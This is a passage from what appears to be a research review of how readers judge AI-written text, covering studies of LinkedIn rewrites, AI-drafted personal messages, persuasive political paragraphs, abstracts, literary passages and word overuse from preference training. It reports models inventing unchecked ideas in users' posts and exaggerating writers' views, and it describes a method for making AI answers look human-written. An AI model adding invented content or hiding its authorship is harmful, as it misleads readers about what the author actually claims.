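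Label experiments also don't measure any direct effect of style. Both groups read the same text, so a stock phrase that irritates everyone lowers both ratings without changing the difference between them. In the research-blog experiment, Keenan and colleagues found that GPT-4's posts scored about 5 to 6% lower than human ones when both were presented as human-written, and that disclosing the AI authorship offset the loss. They suggest that readers disliked being unsure who had written the post. If so, suspicion did more harm than disclosure, but readers may instead have preferred the human writing. The evidence for both findings is also weak (p below 0.1).

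The effect of an AI label is probably a reasonable upper limit on how much stylistic signs reduce belief in a claim. Being sure that AI had written a headline or a policy message reduced readers' belief in it only slightly, so a dash is unlikely to reduce it more. The limit is less certain for trust in the author, because hidden AI use can make a person seem dishonest as well as lazy. To measure that extra loss of trust, researchers would have to vary the stylistic signs and the label separately in the same text.

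## Unlabelled LinkedIn posts, personal messages and research abstracts

Most posts and messages don't carry a label saying whether AI wrote them. To learn how readers respond to AI writing in that situation, researchers have to show them real AI text without a label and, preferably, ask about trust before anyone mentions AI. Studies of LinkedIn posts, personal messages, political opinions and research abstracts have met these conditions to varying degrees.

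### Posts rewritten by a model

Joos and colleagues studied AI-altered text, which a person drafts and a model then rewrites. They searched a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 for requests to alter an existing social media post. They found 53 such requests in about 544,000 conversations, most often for LinkedIn, and based four prompts on them. They then took six real LinkedIn posts written before 2020, when ChatGPT did not yet exist, and had two models rewrite each post with each prompt. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a much smaller model that they ran on their own computer.

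Each of the 214 participants, all LinkedIn users, rated one original post and three rewritten ones on five-point scales. The questions covered trustworthiness and transparency, meaning roughly whether readers could tell what the post was based on. The instructions didn't mention AI. After the ratings, participants saw the same posts again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI.

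Rewriting had no detectable effect on trustworthiness scores. Rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so an average loss of more than about a tenth of a point is unlikely. The result for transparency was much the same. Joos and colleagues had expected the rewritten posts to score higher because they would be clearer.

They attribute the null result mainly to readers' failure to notice the rewriting. Participants correctly identified the origin of 49.1% of the posts, or 56.5% if "don't know" answers are excluded. Because three-quarters of the posts were rewritten, answering "AI" every time would have scored 75%. Comparing the two kinds of post is more informative. Participants suspected AI in 43% of the rewritten posts and 22% of the originals, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. They missed more than half of the rewritten posts but had some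 ability to tell them from the originals.

Trust may have held up because few participants were thinking about authorship when they gave their ratings. The qualities that made a post recognisable as AI writing may also have made it more appealing. The results for the separate prompts and models fit this second explanation.

| Prompt | Average change in length | Rewritten posts suspected | Trust compared with originals, Claude | Trust compared with originals, Gemma |
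|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refine this post" | +4% | 39% | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Fit LinkedIn, but "make it not sound like AI" | +21% | 45% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Fit LinkedIn | +29% | 41% | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Fit LinkedIn and add one new idea | +113% | 49% | +0.25 | −0.07 |

Participants suspected Claude's posts of being AI-written more often than Gemma's (49% against 37%), but trusted them 0.18 points more. They suspected posts slightly more often when the models had been asked not to sound like AI than when the models had been given the plain LinkedIn prompt, though with about 160 judgments per prompt, the difference could easily be chance.

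The prompt that asked for a new idea produced the highest trust ratings, 0.23 points above "Refine this post". Joos and colleagues find this worrying because the model made the idea up and no author had checked it. Readers can't see where an idea came from, so they presumably credited it to the author. However, the plain LinkedIn prompt scored 0.20 points above "Refine this post", so the invented idea added only about 0.03 points on average. It seemed to help Claude's posts and hurt Gemma's. Posts with an invented idea were also twice as long and had many more paragraph breaks, and either difference could have affected the ratings.

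Only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt, Claude with an added idea, was trusted significantly more than the originals, and the difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for eight comparisons. The safer conclusion is that readers didn't penalise the invented material.

At the end of the study, 64% of participants agreed that they had judged the posts partly by how much they sounded like AI. Those who agreed tended to rate the rewritten posts below the originals (r = −0.176), while those who disagreed rated them slightly higher. This is the study's only sign that suspicion reduced trust, and the correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation between readers. The question came after the authorship task, so people who had disliked the rewritten posts may have decided only afterwards that they sounded like AI.

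The study used only six original posts, so its results may not generalise far. Differences between the six posts explained about 5% of the variation in participants' trust, while whether AI had rewritten the post explained less than 0.1%.

### Messages from a friend or a stranger

People might care more about who wrote a thank-you note than who wrote a marketing post. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you message from a close friend, an application from a nanny, a cover letter from a data analyst or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all four, at about 230 words each, and the researchers barely edited them.

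They then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions and asked them to rate Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence. The scores below are standardised, so zero is the average across all participants.

| Condition | What participants learned | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing about how Alex wrote the message | 0.43 |
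| Human | Alex wrote it alone, "word by word" | 0.39 |
| Uncertain | Either Alex or a chatbot could have written all of it | 0.13 |
| AI | A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Participants thought far less of Alex in the AI condition than in the human condition (d = 1.69). Those who received no information thought about as well of Alex as those who were told that Alex had written every word (d = 0.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Merely raising the possibility of AI lowered opinions of Alex moderately (d = 0.51 between the uncertain and no-information conditions).

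Zhu and Molnar used these scores to estimate how strongly participants suspected AI. They assumed that an uncertain reader's impression is a weighted average of the impressions under certainty, just as credence was a weighted average in the earlier worked example:

impression = p × (impression if AI wrote it) + (1 − p) × (impression if Alex wrote it)

In the uncertain condition, p is 19.4%, so participants who had just been told that a chatbot might have written the whole message reacted as if the chance of this were about one in five. The same calculation for the no-information condition gives a value slightly below zero, and the confidence interval allows at most about 6%.

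These figures describe how participants treated Alex, which may differ from what they believed. Participants were not asked how likely it was that AI wrote the message. Zhu and Molnar point out that wrongly accusing a friend may seem worse than being fooled by one, so a reader who seriously suspected AI use might still give Alex the benefit of the doubt. People may also prefer to think that those close to them write their own messages. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. Among the participants themselves, 46% had done so in the previous two weeks.

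A second experiment seven months later, with 654 new participants, repeated the finding with a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants who received no information assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a known human writer. In the AI condition, the apparent lack of effort and doubt that the message reflected the sender's real feelings fully accounted for the penalty.

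People who often used AI, which Molnar describes in The Conversation as at least every other day, were no more suspicious than others. They penalised disclosed AI use slightly less, but when nobody mentioned AI, they assumed a human author like everyone else. The expert readers who were nearly always right about AI articles were also frequent users, but they were paid to check for AI text. A person may be able to recognise AI text and still not consider the possibility when reading a thank-you note.

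ChatGPT wrote every message, so any signs of AI writing in them weren't enough to damage the sender's reputation. But the scenarios were imaginary, and participants had nothing to lose by judging wrongly. The first experiment took place in November 2024, before the em dash became notorious. Readers may have grown warier since then, although the LinkedIn study, which used a 2026 model, also found no average loss of trust.

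### Political opinions that AI made more persuasive

Unlabelled AI writing can even increase trust. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph for each, based on the person's own paragraph, a list of their reasons or just a number showing how far they agreed. Participants could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

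About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without hearing anything about AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions seemed 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. Their writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers were also much more likely to think the writer was well educated and a native speaker of English.

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions affected what readers did. In a trust game, 802 new readers each received 20 pence and could pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. They were told the writer would get three times that amount and could return some. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. In another experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI paragraphs moved their views 1.41 points further on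 a 100-point scale than the human ones did.

Both effects were largest in paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across. There, AI assistance added 2.49 pence and 2.87 points on persuasion. Where the writer came across much the same, it added 0.58 pence and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The readers took part in June 2026, when the supposed signs of AI writing were well known, and they saw text from models released in 2024 and 2025. One of these was DeepSeek V3, which would use about one em dash in a paragraph of 100 to 150 words at the rate Freeburg measured. If such features made readers suspicious, the loss of trust was smaller than the gain from the rest of the writing. Röttger and colleagues didn't ask about suspicion, so some readers may have marked down paragraphs that sounded like AI while others were impressed by them.

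The gain may have come from content as well as style. Readers' impressions changed most when the model received only a number or a few reasons and had to supply its own arguments. When it received a full paragraph to improve or rewrite, the average change was about half as large. AI also helped weak writers most. It made people whose own paragraphs had sounded unconfident seem 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who had already sounded confident.

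Some of the extra trust came from a false impression of the writer. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, but warning them about this didn't lead them to edit more or to choose their own version more often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. The researchers then trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to pick whichever of several AI drafts was closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but it also made the writing seem less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

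### Research abstracts and the question of who wrote them

Readers behave differently when a researcher asks them to look for AI. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with machine learning expertise each evaluated three research abstracts. The researchers took abstracts from papers dated 2019 to 2022 and prepared three versions of each: the original, one edited by a small Llama model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. They told about half the participants which version they were reading and asked the rest to guess.

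Participants guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance. They rarely thought AI had written a whole abstract, but they often suspected it had helped. They suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 human-written abstracts (56%) but only 13 of the 33 fully AI-written ones (39%). One participant blamed a human author's "unnecessarily complicated phrases" on a language model. Another attributed an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher".

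The researchers conclude that beliefs about authorship shaped judgments of quality. On a scale from −2 to 2, abstracts that participants believed to be human-written averaged 0.53 for clarity and 0.51 for engagement (how much they made people want to read the paper). Abstracts believed to be entirely AI-written averaged 0.59 for clarity and 0.43 for engagement. The researchers tested whether each average differed from neutral, but not whether the averages differed from one another. Only ten guesses were "entirely AI-written", so the 0.08 gap in engagement is weak evidence of a difference, and the abstracts in that group scored higher for clarity.

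Average trust did not differ significantly from neutral in any group. It was 0.44 for abstracts that participants believed were written by AI, 0.32 for those they believed were written by a person, and 0.19 for those they believed were written by a person and edited by AI. The last group also scored lowest on clarity and engagement. These low scores might reflect a dislike of mixed authorship, but they could also be due to chance.

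The study's best-known result is that disclosure raised trust, which runs against most label experiments. The averages make it less surprising.

| Actual version | Trust when participants had to guess | Trust when they were told |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Nearly all the gain in trust was for abstracts that a person had written, with or without AI editing. For fully AI-written abstracts, average trust was 0.54 with disclosure and 0.51 without it, although the researchers describe disclosure as increasing trust in these too. They say this because the average was significantly above neutral only with disclosure, which is a poor test when the two averages are so close. The larger gains are also uncertain because each group had only about 35 people.

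Still, disclosure may have helped by letting participants stop looking for signs of AI. Those who knew whether AI had been used wrote more about missing figures and whether the abstract explained the research well. Most of these participants also supported using AI in research, and many thought authors should disclose it, so they may have taken disclosure as a sign of honesty.

### Does suspicion lower ratings, or do low ratings cause suspicion?

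When readers rate a text poorly and also suspect AI, their dislike of the text may have raised the suspicion, just as the suspicion may have lowered the rating. Suppose a reader expects 60% of AI abstracts and 30% of human ones to be confusing (both figures are invented). A confusing abstract then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the reader's estimated probability of AI authorship from, say, 0.30 to 0.46. In this example, the reader would have disliked the abstract just as much without suspecting AI.

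*LLM or Human?* acknowledges that participants may have inferred authorship from quality, and some clearly did. One complained that an abstract contained no results and added that it "feels like LLM generated". The same problem affects Dibia's Amazon reviews and the correlation in the LinkedIn study. Joos and colleagues asked for ratings before they asked about authorship, so the question couldn't have lowered the ratings. But that order doesn't show whether readers who suspected AI did so before or after forming an opinion of the post.

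Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem by choosing at random who would hear about the possibility of AI, so a low opinion of the message can't explain why those participants thought less of Alex. Their comparison is the clearest evidence here that *prompted suspicion*, which arises when someone raises the question, lowers trust more than *unprompted suspicion*, which readers have to think of themselves. The comparison is imperfect because participants in the uncertain condition also read a short description of what chatbots can do. The Airbnb experiment is consistent with the same conclusion, since having to judge each profile's origin lowered trust at least as much as a label did.

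The wording of the question also affects how much suspicion researchers find. Joos and colleagues asked whether a person had written each post without AI and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Their participants suspected AI use in 22% of the human originals. *LLM or Human?* offered three answers, two of which involved AI, and its participants suspected AI use in 56% of the human-written abstracts. The studies also differed in their readers and texts. Neither figure measures how often people suspect AI while scrolling through a feed.

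Outside experiments, another reader may prompt people to consider whether AI wrote a text, for example by replying "this is ChatGPT" to a post. The author could then lose readers' trust over a sign of AI writing that most of them would not have noticed themselves. Teachers, peer reviewers and Wikipedia's clean-up volunteers now look for AI text unprompted, as part of their work. Molnar told Dolan that he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or bad experiences make people more vigilant.

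### How to test a single tell

None of these studies can show how an em dash, a list or a closing summary by itself affects whether readers suspect AI or believe the text. When a model rewrote a LinkedIn post, it changed the wording, length and layout together. The political paragraphs differed in their arguments as well as their style, and everyone who received a given message from Alex read the same text.

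A suitable experiment would use short human-written texts that each make one checkable claim, half of them true and half false. The researchers would prepare two versions of each text that differed only in one sign of AI writing. They would compare an em dash with a comma or colon in the same place, and a list with the same words in a paragraph. The closing summary is harder to test because it adds a sentence and repeats the claim, and repetition might make the claim more believable. The comparison text would need an extra sentence of equal length that repeated nothing. Dozens of base texts would be better than six, since readers' ratings depend so much on which text they see.

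Researchers would then tell each reader, at random, that AI wrote the text, that a person wrote it, or nothing about the author. Readers would first describe their impression in their own words, which would show whether anyone mentioned AI without being asked. They would next say how likely the claim was to be true, from 0 to 100, and rate the author's competence, honesty and goodwill. They would estimate the probability that AI wrote the text only at the end. Another group could answer that question first, to measure how being asked about AI affects the other answers.

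Suppose the dash lowers credence by three points among readers who know nothing about the author. If it lowers credence by the same amount among readers who already know that AI wrote the text, the cause must be something other than suspicion of AI authorship, such as irritation at the style. If it has no effect on them, suspicion is the more likely cause. Readers who are told that a person wrote the text, and believe it, provide a second check.

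The false claims would show whether any extra doubt was useful. A reader who becomes more sceptical of false claims but not of true ones has started to read more carefully. An equal rise in scepticism towards both would mean that the tell had only made the reader more distrustful.

The experiment would have to be large. In the earlier worked example, the predicted fall in credence was about three points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumption) and each reader judges one claim, researchers would need about 1,100 readers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They would need about 2,200 in each of four groups for the same chance of detecting a three-point difference in the dash's effect between readers who know the source and readers who don't. Having each reader judge several claims would reduce these numbers. Röttger and colleagues recruited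 nearly 8,000 people for their persuasion experiment and had each read five paragraphs, so a study of this size is feasible.

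## Literary excerpts and forum answers judged without labels

In two studies, one using literary prose and the other forum answers, readers chose between an unlabeled AI text and an unlabeled human text on the same subject. Raters in preference training choose between two answers in much the same way. In both studies, many readers preferred the AI text, even when it had features that other people take as signs of AI.

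### Passages in the style of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI passages of up to 450 words, written in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a summary of the scene to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI passage.

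The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the summary. They left out the passage that the human writers had imitated. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with three human versions to make 90 more pairs.

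The 28 writers also served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college graduates without special training in writing. The judges chose the better-written passage in some pairs and the one closer to the original author's style in others, making 10,920 judgments in all. The researchers had preregistered the study, committing to their hypotheses and main analyses in advance.

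They report the results as odds ratios, which here means the odds that readers choose an AI passage divided by the odds that they choose a human one. Values below 1 favour the human writers. Because every pair has one winner, the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, so the odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing AI. For the experts' judgments of the prompted models' writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.133. Its square root is 0.365, and odds of 0.365 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.365 / 1.365, or about 27%, that an expert chose the AI passage.

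| Question and type of model | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 28% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' initial preference for human writing as six- to eightfold. This figure is easy to misread, because on quality the experts chose the human passage about 2.7 times as often as the AI one. Their preference also varied by model. They chose the AI passage 19% of the time when it came from GPT-4o or Gemini and 43% of the time when it came from Claude. The Claude result is not clearly different from an even split.

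General readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.08, while the experts' was 0.41. The general readers' 57% preference for AI is therefore an average of very different tastes. It is similar to the result of a New York Times quiz that the researchers cite, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

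The fine-tuned result is based on only 30 AI passages, and GPT-4o corrected their grammar and awkward constructions before anyone judged them. The researchers describe no similar clean-up of the human passages, one of which contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". Some of the AI's advantage may come from this proofreading.

### What clichés explain

To find out why the experts changed their minds, the researchers scored every passage from 0 to 1 with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged nearly all the prompted AI passages, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

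They then used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. They first measured the total link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. For pairs with prompted models, their statistical model predicts that experts would choose a passage scoring 0.1 about 69% of the time and one scoring 0.9 about 31% of the time.

Next they looked for stylistic features that correlated with a high detector score. The strongest correlation, 0.60, was with cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés. Claude listed possible clichés, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted.

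Finally, they put the score and the stylistic features into one model of the experts' choices. To calculate how much of the link between the score and the choices runs through clichés, they multiplied the link between clichés and the score by the link between clichés and the choices. For prompted models, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the overall link, or 25.4% when they included two other features. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was 1.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero.

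The researchers conclude that fine-tuning won the experts over by removing stylistic quirks such as clichés. That is plausible, but the analysis gives it limited support. Nearly all human passages scored close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI passages close to 1, so the experts' dislike of high-scoring passages is mostly their dislike of the prompted models' writing, measured again. The measured features also explain only about a quarter of the link between the scores and the experts' preferences.

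The estimate after fine-tuning is even weaker because only one passage was flagged, which left hardly any variation in the score for clichés to explain. The mediation analysis was also exploratory, and nobody varied the clichés while keeping the rest of a passage the same. Fine-tuning changed much else, including the narrator's voice, the slang and the amount of swearing.

The analysis also doesn't show that experts judged the passages more harshly because they suspected AI, since nobody asked them whether they did. Creative-writing teachers objected to clichés long before chatbots existed, and an expert may dislike one just as much in a classmate's story. The researchers guess that the experts were probably sensing "AI-ness", but the reasons the experts gave sound like ordinary criticism, and none of the 12 published explanations mentions AI. In one passage by GPT-4o, about a man who comes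 out by email, two experts objected to a simile about spaghetti. One of them also complained that the last line, a kind of closing summary, repeated what the narrator had already said.

These 12 explanations are selected examples, and an expert who suspected AI might still have given a literary reason. Telling some experts that people wrote all the passages would help separate suspicion of AI from ordinary dislike of the writing.

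The fine-tuned passages, at least, seem to have raised little suspicion. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the 28 writers a few weeks after the judging and told them they had preferred some of the AI passages. Some were shocked, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Experts and general readers

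General readers reacted differently to the same passages. In the pairs with prompted models, the predicted chance that they would choose a passage for its quality rose from 44% at a detector score of 0.1 to 56% at 0.9. The score made no difference when they judged how close a passage was to the author's style. Experts therefore tended to reject passages with features that software could recognise as AI writing, while general readers were indifferent to them or mildly preferred them.

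The two groups also gave different reasons. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and sentence structure. A last line that spells out the meaning of a scene makes the scene easier to follow but spoils its effect for an expert.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a similar division in five earlier collections of judgments, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the texts, such as sentence length and variation in mood. They then grouped the readers by which features mattered most in these models, without using information about their backgrounds. One group was mainly ordinary readers, whose choices depended more on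 readability, sentence complexity and vocabulary. The other was mainly critics and writers, whose choices depended more on themes, rhythm and changes of mood.

The preference for AI ranged from 57.6% among business students to 2.2% among literary experts. Those figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the groups read different texts. The business students compared a small AI model with average writers, while the experts compared chatbots with stories from The New Yorker. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both groups the same pairs and still found a large gap.

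Expertise may not be the whole cause. The experts earned $75 for every ten judgments of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the experts may have read more carefully. The experts were also trained in writing fiction, which is different from the practice in editing AI drafts that made some readers so good at identifying AI writing.

### Forum answers that looked artificial and won anyway

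Readers in the literary study didn't have to consider who wrote the passages. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, however, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two answers looked more human and which they preferred. The researchers first collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and from Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of popularity, then asked models from four families to write an answer for each level.

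When the models had to write a more popular answer, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Popular answers by real users differed from unpopular ones mainly in emotion and memorable wording. For subjective questions, explicit reasoning had a correlation of 0.64 with intended popularity in answers by the model DeepSeek, and −0.08 with actual popularity in the real answers.

Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a way to make the reasoning in AI answers less explicit. A model marks passages that explain more than necessary, such as sentences that tie a claim to its evidence, causal explanations, enumerated steps and explicit transitions. The researchers' program blanks these out, and a model fills the gaps with less explanation while keeping the answer's position and facts. This made DeepSeek's answers about 29% shorter. Blanking out only the connecting words did much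 less to make the answers resemble real ones, so the excess explanation is evidently not limited to stock transitions.

A hundred university students then compared AI answers with real users' answers to the same questions. They said which looked more like a real user's and which they would rather "like or endorse". The table shows how often the majority chose the AI answer.

| AI answer | Looked more human than the real answer | Preferred to the real answer |
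|---|---|---|
| Unrevised | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Written with a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Revised | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The unrevised answers won most comparisons, although they almost never looked human. The gain from revision is uncertain because each version had only about 130 pairs and the confidence intervals overlap.

Still, students more often preferred the answers that looked human. Judging from the published percentages, 41 of the 132 revised answers looked more human than their rivals, and students preferred 36 of those 41 (88%) and 53 of the other 91 (58%). They preferred unrevised answers that looked less human than their rivals at almost the same rate, 59%. Most of the revised answers' advantage therefore came from the larger share that looked human. This doesn't prove that looking human made answers more popular, because both questions were on the same page and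 students may have been readier to credit a person with an answer they liked.

Readers can think an answer looks artificial and still prefer it, because they judge origin and quality on different evidence. Few people who post on a forum set out every step of their reasoning, so an answer that does so is more likely to come from a model. Someone who wants the question answered may find the same thoroughness useful. The human answers used for comparison may also have been weak, since the test set included answers from all four levels of popularity.

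The students' choices also had no consequences for them and showed little about what they thought of the author. The people who thought less of Alex for sending a chatbot's thank-you note were judging a friend's sincerity, but a Quora answer can be worth endorsing even if the stranger who posted it didn't write it.

### What follows for choosing raters

A company that trains a model on comparisons has to decide whose comparisons to collect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that matched the experts' average choices would score a prompted AI passage about 1.0 point below a human one, while one that matched the general readers' choices would score it about 0.3 points above. Training on the experts' choices would push a model away from its usual literary style, and training on the general readers' choices would reinforce that style.

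The pooled result depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. Each pair with a prompted model had 3 expert judges and 19 general ones. If all 22 votes counted equally, the AI passage would win about 53% of them, which would hide the experts' strong objections. Experts would have to make up about a quarter of the pool before the average favoured the human writers.

Zhang and colleagues had four AI models rank real forum answers, and three of the models did no better than chance at predicting which answers users had voted for.

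A publisher of literary fiction has good reason to prefer experts' judgment, but a company whose users want instructions for a tax form should probably care more about what ordinary readers can follow. What raters are told to look for also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues told everyone who judged quality to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and general readers may have favoured smooth AI prose partly because those words describe it well.

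## Raters who compare model answers: preferred words, length and lists

Preference training can give a model a stylistic habit in two ways. Raters may favour answers that show the habit, or the reward model may overestimate how much they favour it. Evidence supports both, but it is much stronger for length and formatting than for particular words.

### Words that became common during training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model from Meta: the base version, which is a raw text predictor, and the instruction-tuned version, which is the finished assistant. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and had each continue the text. The abstracts dated from 2020, before ChatGPT. Each version wrote more than two million words.

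The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the second halves that the scientists had written. Some increases had nothing to do with style. For example, "radar" rose because a few abstracts were about radar and the tuned version kept to the topic better.

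This comparison doesn't show which part of the later training added the words, because Meta also trained the tuned version to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most plausible cause, so they tested whether people prefer texts with more of these words.

### Thirty pairs of abstracts

They first gave every word an overuse score equal to the word's percentage increase between the two versions, divided by 1,000. "Revolutionize", which rose by 1,160%, scores 1.16, and "of", which rose by 2%, scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores.

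Juzek and Ward then had the tuned Llama write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, kept those of 90 to 110 words, and looked for high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract. They chose 30 pairs with large differences in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, though their lengths were almost the same.

The researchers had discarded any abstract containing one of the 21 best-known AI words, such as "realm" and "groundbreaking". Many readers had turned against "delve" by then, so participants might have rejected a text because it sounded like ChatGPT. The experiment therefore tests less well-known AI words and provides no direct evidence about "delve".

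Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers asked each participant to choose the abstract they preferred overall in 20 of the pairs. They excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings.

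Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference (p < 0.01), but their test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave many. They took a second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, as confirmation (z = 33.2). But that z-score is for a test of whether the average of 0.524 is above zero, and having no preference would give 0.5. The z-score implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a gap that chance could produce (p is about 0.13).

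"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, seems to have had the opposite effect. In pairs where the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" does. They hadn't planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

### How a slight preference can grow

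If the 52.4% preference is real, the Bradley–Terry formula translates it into a difference of only 0.096 between the scores a reward model would give the two abstracts. A rater with such a slight preference still often chooses the other text, but a reward model adds its small bonus every time, so if two answers are otherwise equally good, the one with the favoured words always scores higher.

In the standard theory of preference training, the odds of producing one answer instead of another are multiplied by

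e^(difference in score / τ)

Here τ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the model would originally have written two abstracts equally often, a τ of 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration) gives a multiplier of 6.8, and the trained model would write the favoured abstract 87% of the time. With τ at 0.5, it would write that abstract only 55% of the time. The same formula describes the ideal result of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Meta used this method for Llama 3.

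So a preference too weak for most raters to notice could produce an obvious habit if it is consistent enough for training to pick up. However, this doesn't explain why "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common if raters dislike it. Nor does it explain why preference training didn't make "rather than" more common in the openly documented model that Zamaraeva and colleagues examined, even though raters somewhat favoured the phrase. Raters are a plausible source of some overused words, but other parts of training may matter as much.

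### Raters' tastes and users' tastes

Juzek and Ward point out that complaints about "delve" have come mostly from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South. If the two groups have different tastes, a company could satisfy its raters and still irritate its users. Some commentators have suggested that raters favour words common in their own varieties of English, but follow-up research hasn't confirmed this. Raters' preferences may also reflect their age. They tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have accelerated an ordinary change between generations.

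The experiment can't show that raters and users differ, because it had no comparison group from Europe or North America. People there might have chosen the same abstracts.

The task itself may also produce the preference. Someone skimming two similar summaries of unfamiliar medical research has little basis for choosing between them and may take a scholarly word as a sign of quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often form such preferences on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harmfulness ratings, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but the abstracts in Juzek and Ward's pairs were much alike, which makes a stable preference less likely. Showing people the same pairs again a week later would help settle this,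 as would asking medical researchers who might use the abstracts.

Juzek and Ward leave open whether developers should intervene. Developers who want to could recruit a more varied group of raters or rebalance the comparisons after collecting them.

### Length and formatting on a public leaderboard

Evidence about length and formatting is far more plentiful, and much of it comes from ordinary users. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. LMSYS, the research group that started it, wanted to know how much a model's rank depended on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called *style control*, which adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

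P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·z)

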